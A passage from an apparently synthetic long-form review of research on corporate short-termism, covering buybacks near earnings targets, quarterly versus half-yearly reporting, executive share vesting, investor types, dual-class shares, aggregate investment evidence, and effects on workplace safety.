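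*Innovation Under Pressure* (Almeida, Fos and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that firms drop their weaker projects. It applies the buyback comparison to 2,312 firms with recent patents. Firms that would have narrowly missed their forecast without a buyback spent less on research over the next year but produced more patents, and later patents cited these new ones more often. Only firms that had previously got few patents for their research money cut their budgets, while firms with a good record kept theirs and moved into fields new to them. The economists conclude that a sudden need for cash can make managers choose their projects more carefully.

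Terry found lower growth in patenting among firms that just reached their targets. This may not conflict with the 2024 study, because the two compare different groups. Terry's firms had reached the target by any means, including research cuts, while the 2024 study isolates the temptation to buy back shares and found no sign of extra research cuts in that quarter. A firm that pays for a buyback out of spare cash can leave its best researchers alone, but one looking for profit in the last weeks of the year may have to cancel whatever it can stop quickly, good or bad.

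Patents improved mainly in industries where technology changes fast, such as computer storage, and not in those where projects take many years, such as pharmaceuticals. The improvement is also only in what patents measure, and a company that spends heavily on testing its products can look inefficient by that standard. The result is therefore weak evidence that managers would spare safety research or pre-deployment testing.

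The same incentive seems to do harm outside research. Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?*, used census data on individual plants and found that the incentive to make these buybacks lowered productivity, both at the plants and across the firm. They attribute this to firms investing less in technology that raises productivity and dividing resources poorly among their plants. Lower productivity is hard to reconcile with the idea that managers cut only waste. Taken together, the three buyback papers, which have three economists in common, suggest that a firm can cut its weaker research while also letting its factories become less productive.

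Most of these effects are modest. A fall in research spending equal to 3% of the average is easy to miss in a single firm's accounts, and in any one year most firms are not very close to their targets. The total could still matter if the same firms are near a target quarter after quarter, or if the spending they cut protects other people. Economists have therefore made similar comparisons for injuries at work, and others have studied managers who will soon be able to sell their shares.

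### Cancer trials and the patent clock

Managers with a quarterly target are tempted to postpone things for a few months. The more serious worry is that firms never start research that takes ten or fifteen years to pay off. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) used cancer trials to test whether firms neglect such research. Terry cites them and Stein on the long-standing suspicion that pressure for profit reduces innovation.

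Cancer is a useful case because a firm can choose between quick and slow research within the same field of medicine. If most people with an advanced cancer die within a year or two, researchers can soon tell whether a drug prolongs life. With an early cancer, or a drug meant to prevent cancer, they may have to wait a decade or more.

A shortage of slow trials would not prove short-termism, because patents also discourage them. A US patent normally lasts 20 years from the date of application, and drug companies usually apply before they begin trials. Without the extensions that can restore some of the lost time, a drug that needs 3 years of trials has 17 years of protected sales, and one that needs 12 years has only 8. If each earns 100 a year, the first brings in 1,700 over that period and the second 800, so even a perfectly patient firm would prefer the first.

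If patent protection started only when a drug went on sale, both drugs would have the same number of protected years, but the slower drug's income would still arrive nine years later. At an 8% cost of capital, that delay halves the income's value today, which is an ordinary cost of waiting. Managers who insist on a 12% return even though capital costs 8% will value the slower drug at only 36% of the faster one, and the difference between 50% and 36% is short-termism.

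The two explanations call for different remedies. Starting the patent clock later would help with slow trials but not with impatient managers. Letting firms test drugs against an early sign of success, such as a change in a blood test, would shorten trials and so ease both problems. If research then surged, it would be unclear which problem had been holding firms back. Comparing listed and private drug companies would be more informative, because both face the same patent law. If private firms avoided long trials just as much, a stock market listing would be an unlikely cause.

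## Changes in reporting rules, share vesting and ownership

A new law on how often firms must report is more useful to researchers than comparisons based on earnings targets or stock market listing. Firms have some control over whether they reach a target, and their owners decide whether to list them, but a new law changes the pressure on many firms at once, and few of them asked for it.

### From one report a year to four

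The SEC has had the power to require quarterly reports since its creation in 1934, but companies resisted for decades, according to *Comment Letter on the SEC’s Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026), by a group of accounting academics in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. In 1946 the SEC proposed quarterly profit reports, but after strong objections it required only quarterly sales figures. It tried again in 1952 and instead dropped even the sales figures. In 1955 it began requiring half-yearly reports, and in 1970 it replaced them with quarterly ones. Throughout this period some firms reported more often than the law required, partly because the New York Stock Exchange had encouraged them to since the 1920s.

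*Frequent financial reporting and managerial myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) uses this uneven history to study American firms between 1950 and 1970 with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that firms moving from annual to half-yearly reports cut investment from 9% of their assets to 8%, while firms whose reporting stays the same raise it from 9% to 9.7%. The method uses the second group's rise to estimate how the first group's investment would have changed without the extra reports, so the estimated effect is a fall of 1.7 percentage points.

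The three economists found a large fall in investment, equal to 1.7% of total assets or 22% of investment (Cato Institute, 2020). Their estimates using other definitions of investment were 1.5% and 1.9% of assets.

The firms' efficiency and sales growth declined, which is why Kraft and colleagues favour short-termism as the explanation. If frequent reports had only stopped managers from wasting money, the firms should have become more efficient.

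This result is a little puzzling, because cancelling a factory does little to raise the next reported profit. Managers may have wanted to avoid showing investors a new factory's early losses, since some of its costs, such as hiring and training workers before there is anything to sell, reduce profit immediately.

The firms that changed their reporting may also have differed from those that didn't. Most companies that already reported frequently had chosen to, while many of the others had resisted. If the reluctant firms were in industries with worsening prospects, their investment would have fallen relative to the rest whatever the reporting rules.

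### Why the number of reports might matter

Suppose a project costs 4 between January and March and brings in 5 between April and June. A firm that reports every half-year shows investors a gain of 1. A firm that reports every quarter first shows them a loss of 4, because the income comes after the first report. A manager there who cares about the share price in April may therefore decide against the project.

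This argument applies best to quick projects. A slower project that costs 10 now and returns 15 in five years lowers the next reported profit by 10 whether the report covers three months or six. Quarterly reporting might still discourage such a project by giving managers more deadlines at which they could be tempted to cancel it, but the main problem, that the cost is reported years before the return, would remain if firms reported half as often.

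Frequent reports also have the benefit of bringing more information into share prices. In a theoretical paper, Kanodia and colleagues weigh this benefit against the damage to managers' choice of projects and conclude that more frequent disclosure can leave a firm worse off. According to CFA Institute's *How Frequent Financial Reporting Can Cause Managerial Short-Termism* (2014), a digest of research on the question, well-designed pay contracts may reduce the damage.

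The effect on research is a more direct test of whether frequent reporting discourages slow projects. *Financial Reporting Frequency and Corporate Innovation* (Fu, Kraft and colleagues, 2020) compared firms that began reporting more often with similar firms that did not, and found that more frequent reporting significantly reduced innovation. According to the Cato Institute, a firm with patents would produce two fewer patents and receive 12 fewer citations from other firms' patents.

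Rivals might have gained from the extra information, which would make the loss to the economy smaller than the loss to the reporting firms. Fu and colleagues found no statistically significant gain among other firms in the same industry.

Copying by rivals could still explain part of the original fall in patents. A firm has less reason to invent something if its accounts help competitors notice and copy it. *Reporting regulation and corporate innovation* presents evidence for this from Europe, where rules that forced firms to publish their accounts discouraged innovation. A patient firm would react the same way, so a fall in patents after a disclosure rule is weaker evidence of short-termism than it first appears.

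Not every kind of disclosure reduces innovation. In 2004 the SEC required firms to give fuller and faster accounts of important events in their 8-K reports, which they file between their regular accounts. Chen found in *The Importance of Regulatory Shifts in 8-K Disclosures on Corporate Innovation* that innovation rose afterwards. These reports may help investors understand a firm's prospects, while an extra quarterly profit figure mostly gives them another number to compare with a forecast. If so, the content of disclosures matters at least as much as their frequency.

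### Britain's seven years of quarterly reporting

The UK moved from half-yearly to quarterly reporting in 2007 and dropped the quarterly requirement in 2014, according to EIN Presswire's *The End of Quarterly Reporting in the United States?*. The European Union introduced its own in 2004 and abolished it in 2013. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017) studied both British changes. Even if frequent reporting harms investment, a British study could easily find a smaller effect than Kraft and colleagues found in the United States.

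Many British firms kept reporting quarterly after the requirement ended, so removing it had a limited effect on behaviour. If one firm in ten stopped, and each firm that stopped raised its investment by 1.7% of assets, as the American estimate would suggest, average investment across all firms would rise by only 0.17% of assets. That increase would be hard to distinguish from ordinary yearly variation.

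An estimate based only on the firms that stopped quarterly reporting would be larger but less reliable. A firm may stop because investors already ignore it, or because it is short of money and wants to save on accountants. Its later investment would then reflect those problems as well as the change in reporting.

The American rule was also a bigger change for some firms. Some were publishing accounts only once a year in the 1950s, so the half-yearly rule gave their investors the first official information between annual reports. British investors in 2007 already received two reports a year, along with constant news and analysts' forecasts. Soon after the British rule took effect, the financial crisis began and cut investment for reasons unrelated to reporting.

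The American estimates are therefore more useful as evidence that reporting rules can affect investment than as a guide to what would happen if a modern country relaxed them. The British experience is a closer guide, because Britain actually removed a reporting requirement, and firms could keep reporting and often did.

### The American plan for half-yearly reports

Half-yearly reporting was still a proposed rule when the SEC last updated its page on the subject, on 31 July 2026. The public comment period had ended on 6 July (Cleary Gottlieb, 2026), but the SEC had received so many comments that it was still posting them at the end of the month. The rule cannot take effect until the SEC's commissioners vote on a final version.

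SEC rules have taken about 18 months from proposal to final version, according to Bloomberg's *SEC Semiannual Reporting Plan Advances to White House for Review* (2026). Counting from May 2026, a final rule would come in about November 2027, but SEC Chair Atkins has promised to move faster. An earlier attempt to change the reporting rules stalled after a request for comments in 2018 and a public discussion in 2019.

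Under the proposal, a company would choose half-yearly reporting for the coming year by ticking a box on its annual report, and could not change that choice until the year ended. It would then file a six-month report with the same kinds of information as today's quarterly reports, within 40 or 45 days depending on the type of company. National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) notes that Nasdaq has its own rule requiring quarterly figures. SpaceX and Anthropic both trade on Nasdaq, so they could not take full advantage of the SEC's change unless Nasdaq also changed its rule.

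Most large and medium-sized companies will probably keep reporting quarterly, partly because many loan agreements require quarterly information, according to a law firm's commentary, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* (Mondaq).

Firms that chose to stop filing quarterly reports might not ease the pressure on their managers. The academics who wrote to the SEC cite a study by Li and Ramesh of more than 240,000 filings from 1996 to 2006. About 80% of quarterly reports came out after the firm had already announced its profit, and share prices barely reacted to them. Investors respond to the announcement. If a firm kept making one every quarter without filing the report, its managers would face the same forecasts as before.

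Fewer formal reports might make short-termism easier to hide. The academics note that firms whose managers seem to adjust reported profit more include fewer accounting details in their voluntary announcements. In Stein's model, short-termism arises because investors can't see what managers have given up, so less detail would not help. The academics still support letting firms choose how often to report, because the best frequency probably differs between firms.

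According to an analysis on the site of a fund industry group, MFA (2026), the SEC's dollar estimates of costs and benefits rest on a few inputs and leave out important effects that the SEC itself had identified. In a survey of more than 2,500 CFA Institute members, about 70% opposed letting companies choose how often to report, and nearly 85% worried that companies would become harder to compare.

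Investors may also think that the debate should focus on managers' pay and incentives instead of reporting frequency. In a survey described in another letter to the SEC, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 85% of respondents considered pay and incentives significantly more important for long-term decisions than a 90-day change in reporting. Investors are not neutral judges, because they have an interest in keeping frequent reports, but theory also gives pay an important role.

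### When executives can sell their shares

Companies often pay executives in shares that vest only after several years, which is when the executives gain full rights to them. An executive whose shares vest next month may care a great deal about next month's price, and has less reason to protect the firm's future than one with the same number of shares vesting in four years.

Suppose the manager in the earlier example, who shifts profit forward, puts a weight of 0.05 on today's share price in three ordinary years and 0.2 in a fourth year, when all her shares vest. With the other numbers unchanged, the firm loses about 0.06 in each ordinary year and 1.25 in the vesting year, or 1.42 in total. If a quarter of the shares vested each year instead, her weight would be 0.0875 every year and the total loss would be about 0.74.

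Spreading the same shares over more vesting dates cuts the damage by almost half, because large distortions do disproportionately more harm than small ones. The calculation assumes that the holder wants to sell the shares and that her concern for the share price rises in proportion to the number vesting. A founder who intends to keep her shares should hardly react to a vesting date.

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017) studied how growth in research and other investment changes when executives' shares vest. Vesting dates make a good test of short-termism because boards usually set them years in advance. Managers who cut projects only because they have turned out badly should be no more likely to do so in a year when many of their shares vest.

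The test can mislead if boards match vesting dates to projects. A board might hire an executive to run a four-year research programme and give her shares that vest when it ends. Research spending would then fall in the vesting year because the programme was over.

Ladika and Sautner (2020) studied accelerated vesting, in which a company lets executives have their shares or options earlier than planned. This avoids the problem of a vesting date set to match a project, since the original date no longer applies. But the board's reason for bringing the date forward matters. A board that wants to reward executives before selling the company may also be planning to cut research, whereas a board responding to a new accounting or tax rule probably has no such plan.

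### Frequent traders and patient funds

Pension funds, insurers and investment funds own most of the shares in large American companies. Some of these institutions hold shares for years, while others trade them often. Bushee (1998) studied whether the frequent traders affect managers' willingness to cut research, and Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales (2013) studied the relationship between institutional ownership and innovation more generally.

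An institutional investor that plans to sell its shares next month gains from a good profit figure. One that expects to keep its shares, or owns enough of the firm to make investigation worthwhile, has a reason to find out how the firm achieved the figure. Grouping both kinds together could therefore hide opposite effects.

Informed owners might also make managers more willing to take risks. Suppose a project costs 10 and has a 40% chance of bringing in 30, for an average profit of 2. Success would benefit the manager's career by 1, and dismissal would harm it by 3. If the owners dismiss her after any failure, her expected gain from the project is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, so she turns it down. If they look into failures and dismiss her after only one in ten, her expected gain is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.22, so she goes ahead.

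The effects of ownership are hard to study because investors choose their firms. Frequent traders may prefer companies that produce a lot of short-term news, and patient funds may prefer companies with promising laboratories. Asker and colleagues found that listed firms responded less to opportunities when frequent traders held more of the shares, but this may reflect which firms those traders chose rather than an effect of their ownership.

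Investors may choose a firm because of its research, which makes it hard to tell whether they also influence that research. One way to address this is to study firms that join a major stock index, because funds that track the index have to buy the shares whatever their managers think of the firm's research. But these funds hold hundreds of companies and rarely trade, so their effect may differ from that of an investor who picked the firm deliberately. Firms also usually join an index after growing, and growth alone can change their research budgets.

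### Analysts

When more analysts cover a firm, it faces more forecasts and more questions when it misses them. Investors also get more information, which could make it easier for the firm to raise money for a long project. He and Tian (2013) studied how analyst coverage affects innovation. In *How Does Earning Pressure Inhibit Corporate Innovation*, Marchesini (2021) lists their work and Fu and colleagues' paper among the studies in which earnings pressure reduced the number of patents, but describes the causal evidence as a whole as inconclusive.

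Analysts tend to follow large and growing companies, so comparing firms with many analysts to firms with few is weak evidence of what coverage causes. The closure of a bank's research department is a better test, because the firms it covered lose an analyst for reasons that probably have nothing to do with their own projects. But this test only measures the effect of losing one of several analysts. A company that goes from no coverage to constant attention, as happens around an IPO, might react quite differently.

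Counting a firm's own patents may also exaggerate the harm. Bernstein found that newly listed firms obtained many patents by buying other companies. A firm under pressure from analysts could close a laboratory and buy a start-up, since the price of an acquisition does not reduce profit in the same way as researchers' salaries. It would then produce fewer patents but might not lose access to new technology. Acquisitions would not help with work that a firm has to do itself, such as finding faults in its own products.

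### Activist funds

Activist funds buy a stake in a firm and press its managers to make changes, often selling a division, cutting costs or returning cash to shareholders. Critics regard them as the clearest case of impatient investors. Brav and colleagues (2018) studied how these funds affect research spending and patents, which are more informative together than either is alone.

Suppose a firm spends 100 on research and obtains 20 patents a year. After a fund buys a stake, the firm spends 80 and still obtains 20. It now gets 25% more patents for each unit of spending, which suggests that the managers had been wasting money. But patents come from work done over several years, so some of the new ones may come from research funded by the old budget. A decline might not appear until after the fund has sold its stake.

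Like buyout funds, activists choose their targets. They look for underperforming firms, some of which would have recovered without help.

The strongest argument for the funds is that they can see waste that other shareholders miss or are too small to act on. This fits Almeida and colleagues' finding that firms in need of cash mainly cut research that had produced few patents. But the argument is weaker for spending whose benefits are hard to measure, such as product testing.

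### Do control shares protect long-term investment?

A founder who worries about these pressures can list her company and keep control of it. She commonly does this by issuing two classes of shares, one with ten votes each for herself and one with a single vote each for everybody else. If she owns a fraction s of all shares, her part of the votes is:

10s ÷ (10s + 1 − s)

With 30% of the shares she has about 81% of the votes, and with 10% she still has about 53%. She loses her majority only when her stake falls to one eleventh, or about 9%.

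Control shares remove most of the threat of a takeover and protect the chief executive who holds them from shareholders who want to replace her. If fear of losing her job made her cautious, she should become more willing to back slow or risky projects. The closest support in the IPO evidence is Bernstein's finding that research suffered less where the chief executive also chaired the board, although such chief executives rarely have the security of a majority of votes.

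Some pressure remains even if she doesn't plan to sell her own shares. Her employees' shares still rise and fall with the market, and if the company needs to raise more money, it has to satisfy new investors.

This protection also entrenches managers, because shareholders can no longer remove one who is doing badly. Suppose the founder controls the vote whether she owns 30% or 10% of the shares, and she wants a project that would cost the company 10 and earn nothing, but whose enjoyment is worth 2 to her. If she owns 30%, her part of the loss is 3, so she refrains. If she owns 10%, it is only 1, so she goes ahead.

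Control shares may do more harm as a firm ages. Founders tend to sell shares over time, so they lose less money from their mistakes but keep control of the firm. Their knowledge may also matter less. A founder who understood a new technology better than any investor at the time of the IPO may not understand the one that replaces it fifteen years later, or may pass control to heirs who understand neither technology.

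This is difficult to check by comparing firms with and without control shares. Investors are more willing to accept weak voting rights from a founder they admire, so companies that list with control shares may start with better prospects. Their early success would then make control shares look helpful, and their advantage would shrink as they grew older and more ordinary, even if entrenchment did no harm. To separate the effect of control shares from that of better starting prospects, researchers need cases in which voting rights change while the founder, the business and the founder's stake stay the same.

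Some companies limit entrenchment with a sunset clause, which turns control shares into ordinary ones after a set number of years or once the founder's stake falls below a threshold. A time limit brings back some short-term pressure before it expires. If control ends after seven years, a founder in her sixth year has to consider how her record will look to the shareholders who will soon be able to dismiss her, so a project that pays off in year ten becomes less attractive. A limit based on her stake avoids that deadline and more directly prevents her from keeping control while owning little of the company, but it also gives her a reason to hold on to shares just to stay in charge.

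## What share prices and economy-wide figures show

Some listed firms cut worthwhile spending when they are about to miss a forecast, but sceptics doubt that this does much damage overall. They argue that if the stock market made American companies neglect the future on a large scale, the effects would show up in public figures. Companies' total research spending would fall, and investors would put low prices on young firms that lose money while they grow. Funds that own private companies would earn unusually high returns, because they could take on the slow projects that listed firms turn down, or buy firms that the stock market had priced too low.

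### Profits, research and the returns on private funds

Kaplan (2018), in *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, noted that critics had been accusing American companies of short-termism for at least 35 years. If they were right, a company that neglected research in the early 1980s should have been running out of new products by the 2000s, and short-termism should eventually have lowered corporate profits. Kaplan looked at profits, company valuations, and the investments and returns of venture capital and buyout funds, and found little long-term evidence for the critics' predictions.

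The returns on private funds are a weaker test of short-termism in listed firms than they appear. Suppose a listed firm is worth 100 under its present managers and would be worth 120 if they took on every worthwhile project. A fund that buys the firm for 105 and takes on those projects gains 15. If several funds bid against each other, the price may reach 118, and the winner gains only 2. The fund's returns would then look ordinary even though short-termism had been costing the firm 20.

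In *Looking for the Economy-Wide Impact*, a chapter of his book *Missing the Target*, Harvard law professor Mark Roe (2022) rejects the widespread belief that companies have cut research severely. American companies' research spending has risen steadily, and faster than the economy. Roe thinks this lowers the stakes, because the question becomes whether spending is rising fast enough. Gosling (2022), in a review of the book also titled *Missing the Target*, points out that the persistent decline has been in government-funded research.

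It is hard to judge from a total whether research is rising fast enough. Terry's estimate of the damage, about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year, would be too small to notice in national figures, because growth often changes by a whole point from one year to the next. The loss could still be large in money. An earlier version of his paper, which he summarised on VoxEU, put the cost to consumers at roughly $50 billion a year. That version also found that short-termism lowered the average firm's value by 1%, whereas the later version found the opposite.

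Roe doubts that the stock market caused the decline in physical investment. *Mark Roe on Leo Strine and the Big Picture* summarises his comparison of the United States with the rest of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Capital spending has been declining more sharply in the other countries, including some without strong stock markets or activist shareholders. Something else must therefore be reducing investment in much of the rich world. The stock market could still have a smaller effect, because American investment might have fallen even less without it.

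In a separate paper from April 2022, Roe (2022) reviewed economists' studies of stock market short-termism and found no consensus among them.

### Buybacks and new shares

People who argue that companies keep too little capital to invest usually cite payouts to shareholders. Between 2007 and 2016, S&P 500 companies spent $4.2 trillion on share buybacks and $2.8 trillion on dividends, together equal to 96% of their profits. Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, was among those who linked such payouts to underinvestment.

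Fried and Wang (2018) objected in *Short-Termism and Capital Flows* that capital also flows from shareholders to companies. Companies issue new shares to raise cash, buy other businesses and pay staff. If a company buys back shares for $100 and gives its employees shares worth $60, which they sell to investors, shareholders as a group have received only $40, and the other $60 has in effect gone on pay. Fried and Wang estimated that listed companies issued $2.3 trillion of shares to employees over the decade, more than the $1.6 trillion they sold for cash.

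After subtracting new shares, S&P 500 companies paid out 50% of their profits, and all listed companies together paid out 41%. Smaller listed companies took in $407 billion more from shareholders than they paid out. Fried and Wang (2020) found moderate net payouts in the European Union as well. The Roosevelt Institute's *Corporate Stocks* (2018) stresses that more money flows out to shareholders than comes back through new shares. Fried and Wang's totals also show a net outflow, of about $3.3 trillion, so the dispute is over whether that is too much.

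By the end of the period, listed companies were spending a record share of revenue on research, and their cash holdings had grown from $3.3 trillion to $4.9 trillion. These figures make it hard to believe that buybacks left listed companies as a group unable to invest. They are weaker evidence about whether companies were willing to invest. Fried and Wang infer that there were too few good opportunities to absorb the cash, but cash would also pile up if managers required too high a return before investing. Some individual firms may also have paid out too much despite the healthy totals, as Fried and Wang acknowledge.

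### Do investors undervalue distant profits?

In 2020 the stock market valued Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Facebook at about $4.6 trillion in total. Roe, in a book extract in Business Law Today, gives this as a reason not to worry about the market. But most of these companies were already very profitable, so their prices are a poor test of how investors treat firms that have yet to make a profit.

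Summers (2017), in *Case Still Out on Whether Corporate Short-Termism Is a Problem*, cited "unicorns", start-ups that investors value at $1 billion or more, as evidence against short-termism. Some had no revenue or no fully developed product. Unicorns are usually private, so venture investors set these prices, but these investors would be unlikely to pay so much if they expected the stock market to undervalue the companies later. Summers added that companies with the highest immediate cash flows have historically earned the highest share returns. If investors overvalued quick cash, they would pay too much for these companies and earn poor returns afterwards.

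Share prices cannot settle the whole dispute, because in Stein's model investors value firms correctly on average, and managers harm firms by trying to impress investors. Smithers (2021), in *Short termism The False Debate*, similarly argued that share returns could settle the question only if the harm came through the market's reaction. He traced short-termism to a change in managers' pay in the 1990s and blamed it for slower growth in the United States and Britain. But growth can slow for many reasons, so the timing alone is weak evidence for his claim.

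Haldane and Davies (2011), in *The Short Long*, a Bank of England speech, tested whether investors undervalue distant profits. Leaving out the price at which an investor eventually sells, their equation for a share price is:

price = sum over future years k of xᵏ × dividendₖ ÷ (1 + d)ᵏ

Here d is the normal yearly discount rate, including an allowance for the firm's risk. Investors discount the future normally if x is 1, but take off an extra 5% for each year they wait if x is 0.95. Haldane and Davies illustrated the effect with three projects that each cost $60, using a normal discount rate of about 8.5%.

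| Project's income | Value with normal discounting | Value when x is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| $28 a year in years 6 to 10 | $73 | $49 |
| $10 a year for ten years | $66 | $52 |
| $16 a year in years 1 to 5 | $63 | $55 |

All the projects are worth doing with normal discounting, but none is worth its cost when x is 0.95, and the slowest drops from best to worst.

Haldane and Davies estimated x, which is below 1 when investors discount future income too heavily, by comparing the share prices of 624 British and American firms with their dividends and prices over the next five years. They found no sign of short-termism for 1985 to 1994, when x was 1.001. For 1995 to 2004 it was 0.938, and for information technology firms 0.892. They concluded that investors were discounting future income by 5% to 10% a year too much.

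The method's weakness is that anything that makes shares cheaper than the model predicts will lower x. If investors demand a 14% return because a firm is risky and the model assumes only 8%, x will be about 0.95 even if nobody is impatient. The estimates also depend on how the economists combine the years. The average of the separate yearly figures was 0.99, while a single estimate for the whole period was 0.937. The technology result is odd because those years include the dotcom boom, when investors paid very high prices for companies with no profits.

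Later research did not settle the question. Davies, Haldane and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the costs of short-termism*, estimated how much short-termism might cost by distorting the cost of capital and companies' investment plans. Sampson and Shi (2023), in *Are U.S. firms becoming more short-term oriented?*, found that investors discounted American firms' expected cash flows more and more heavily between 1980 and 2013. In an earlier version, *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented*, they conceded that research spending was at an all-time high and that share prices were historically high relative to profits. But share prices can rise even while investors discount distant profits more than they should, because lower interest rates raise the value of those profits.

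Surveys provide more direct evidence about managers. Haldane and Davies cite a 1995 survey, co-written by Summers, in which chief executives of large American companies applied discount rates of around 12%, well above shareholders' average returns. That hurdle rate looks excessive, although managers may set it high to correct for the optimism of the staff who propose projects.

### McKinsey's long-term firms

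Barton, Manyika and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Economic Impact of Short-Termism*, compared the performance of 615 large and medium-sized American listed firms. Their work for McKinsey, the consulting firm, scored each firm against its industry on five measures:

- how much it invested relative to the wear on its existing assets
- how far its profit depended on accounting entries instead of cash
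- whether profit grew faster than revenue
- whether earnings per share grew faster than profit
- how often it beat or missed its earnings target by less than two cents

Barton and colleagues classed a firm as long-term if it scored above its industry's median in at least 12 of 15 years, or clearly shifted toward the long term halfway through that period. Between 2001 and 2014, the 164 long-term firms increased their revenue by 47% more than the other firms, and their profits by 36% more. Their research spending grew by 8.5% a year from 2007 to 2014, against 3.7% at the other firms. Barton and colleagues estimate that the United States would have gained more than five million additional jobs if every firm had created as many as the long-term firms did.

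Summers thought the case was unproven. Golfers with long swings hit the ball further, he wrote, but if he copied them he would miss the ball and perhaps hurt his back. Similarly, a company with good ideas and able managers can afford to invest heavily and ignore forecasts, but a mediocre company that copied it might lose money. Comparing firms within an industry does not solve this problem, because some firms in every industry are better than others.

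Firms also score better on the index when their revenue grows quickly relative to their profit, so the faster revenue growth of high-scoring firms is partly a product of how the index is built. The sample included only firms with continuous revenue data from 2000 to 2015, which leaves out firms that bet on a distant project and went bankrupt. *Corporate short-termism is a frustratingly slippery idea*, a column in The Economist, described the remaining 73% of firms as short-termist in McKinsey's classification, but some of them may have scored above the median in 11 years out of 15.

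Barton and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot establish causation, yet they conclude that short-termism has led to millions fewer jobs. Their figures support the claim that successful listed firms can invest for the long term more strongly than the claim that other firms would succeed by copying them. They also studied no private firms, so their comparison cannot show how being listed affects a firm.

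### AI data centres as a current test

Alphabet, Meta and other listed technology companies are spending heavily on data centres for AI, and much of the profit, if it comes, is years away. Public investors have also supplied new money, including the roughly $156 billion that SpaceX and Anthropic raised when they listed, though not all of it is for AI. Those sums are hard to reconcile with the idea that stock-market investors won't fund slow projects. But a high share price can reflect excitement as well as patience, since some buyers may only hope to sell at a higher price next month.

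Share price movements after a company raises its spending plans are difficult to interpret. Suppose a company worth 2,000 announces it will spend 20 more on data centres. If investors expect the spending to bring in profits worth 25 today, the company's value should rise by 5, or 0.25%. If they expect only 12, it should fall by 8, or 0.4%, which would be a sensible response to a bad project.

A 5% drop would wipe out 100, five times the new spending. Investors must then have learned something else, perhaps that spending will stay high for years or that the existing business is slowing. Companies often announce spending plans with their quarterly results, so investors react to both at once. Whether managers keep building after the shares fall is better evidence about short-termism than the fall itself.

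Data centres are also easy for investors to see. In a theoretical model from Dessaint and co-authors, the quality of investors' information affects investment less when investors can easily observe the firm's spending. Heavy spending on data centres is therefore weak evidence about spending on work that outsiders cannot see, and managers who want to impress investors may even build too many data centres.

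### Spending that the totals hide

If an AI developer raised its research budget from 100 to 110 but halved the part spent on pre-deployment testing, from 6 to 3, it would look more long-term in Roe's figures. Investors who saw only the total would not know about the cut.

Investors would not learn much by waiting for accidents either. Suppose the full testing programme lowers the chance of a serious accident from 4% a year to 2%. A company with the full programme then has about a 90% chance of going five years without a serious accident, and a company with no programme has about an 82% chance. Investors comparing the two records would usually see no difference, and the company without the programme would report higher profits because it spent less.

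Longer horizons would not fix harm to outsiders either. In *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?*, Roe (2022) expects a longer stock market horizon to do little or nothing about climate change. Gosling's review of *Missing the Target* favours stronger regulation and more regulatory staff, so that companies pay for the harm they cause.

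## Evidence from injuries, pollution and bank risk

A firm that cancels a good research project loses future profit of its own, so its shareholders have a reason to object. But cutting safety work may cost a firm very little, because the people hurt are often outside the firm. Chen and Wittry (2026), in *Production and Externalities*, cite drug companies that market opioids aggressively, causing addiction and overdoses that cost society far more than the companies' legal liabilities. Studies of patents and research budgets are therefore an imperfect guide to safety spending, and records of workplace injuries, pollution and risky bank lending are more relevant.

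### How much of the harm the firm pays for

Suppose a safety test costs 10 now and lowers the chance of an accident in five years' time from 3% to 1%. The accident would cost the firm 200 in repairs and lost sales, and would cost outsiders 2,000. Courts and regulators make the firm pay a fraction f of the outsiders' losses. The test is then worth this much to the firm today:

0.02 × (200 + 2,000f) ÷ (1 + h)⁵

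Here h is the hurdle rate. A patient manager uses the 6% cost of capital, and a manager under pressure uses 11.8%, as in the earlier example from Stein's model.

| Share of outsiders' losses the firm pays | Value of the test to a patient manager | Value to a manager under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| A quarter | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| All | 32.9 | 25.2 |

Both managers skip the test if the firm pays none of the outsiders' losses, and both run it if the firm pays all of them. Patience changes the decision only when the firm pays between about 23% and 34% of the losses. So if a study finds no difference between listed and private firms, both kinds may be careful or both may be careless.

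Research also benefits outsiders, but a firm can usually sell enough of what it discovers to make good projects worthwhile. How much a firm gains from safety work varies much more. Greenhouse gases harm people all over the world and cost the polluter little, while an employer bears a fair part of the cost of a workplace injury through lost time, insurance premiums and lawsuits.

### Injuries at firms that just reach a forecast

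Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury and illness rates at firms that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with the rates at firms that missed or comfortably beat them. They used records from individual workplaces collected by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal workplace safety regulator. OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured at firms that met or just beat forecasts, against about one in 27 at the other firms. At a firm with 10,000 workers, that difference is roughly 46 injured people.

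After adjusting for other differences, the two researchers estimated the increase in workplace injuries at 5% to 15% in a sample of 868 firms. Their article *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), reposted by MEC&F Expert Engineers, attributes the increase to employees having more work to do and managers cutting spending, including on safety.

The firms that comfortably beat their forecasts had fewer injuries. They should have had the most if busy years, rather than pressure from analysts, had raised both profit and injuries. As with Terry's study of research spending, the gap does not measure how much more dangerous any one firm became. The study also compares only listed firms, and a private firm that has to meet a lender's targets might overwork its staff in the same way.

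### Injuries after a change of owner

If stock market pressure causes injuries, injury rates should fall when a firm leaves the market. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found a large and lasting fall in injury rates after buyouts of listed American firms. The 2020 version of their study covers 395 workplaces with at least 100 employees, at firms that private equity funds bought between 1997 and 2007. They matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same narrow industry, and compared the four years before the buyout with the four years after.

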